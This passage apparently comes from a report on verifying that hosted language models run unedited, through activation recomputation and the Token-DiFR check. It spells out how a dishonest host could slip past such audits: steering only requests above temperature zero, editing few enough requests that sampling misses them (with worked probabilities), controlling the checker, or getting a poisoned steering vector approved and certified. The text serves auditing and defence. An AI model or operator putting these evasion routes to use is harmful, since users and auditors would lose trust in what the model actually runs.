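Recomputing activations requires the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't do it themselves. The company could check its own servers or give an outside auditor access.

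The checker also needs the exact input, including any system prompt and formatting. When Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, two of those with high mismatch scores were using an older chat format and system prompt. A mismatch therefore shows that something differs from the reference, but not that anyone edited the activations.

Token-DiFR also requires the host to use a known random seed, except at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. A dishonest host could answer temperature-zero requests without steering and steer the rest.

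Checking a random sample works well for edits that affect every request, but an attacker can choose to edit activations in only a few. If a service handles a million requests a day and 100 of them are edited, checking 1% gives a 63% chance of including at least one edited request. With 10 edited requests, the chance is about 10%.

Recomputation adds no security if the attacker controls both the host and the checker, since the attacker can make the checker report a match. It also can't reveal that an approved steering vector is malicious, because the checker has to add the same vector to get the expected activations. A poisoned vector therefore passes this check, and its certificate passes too.
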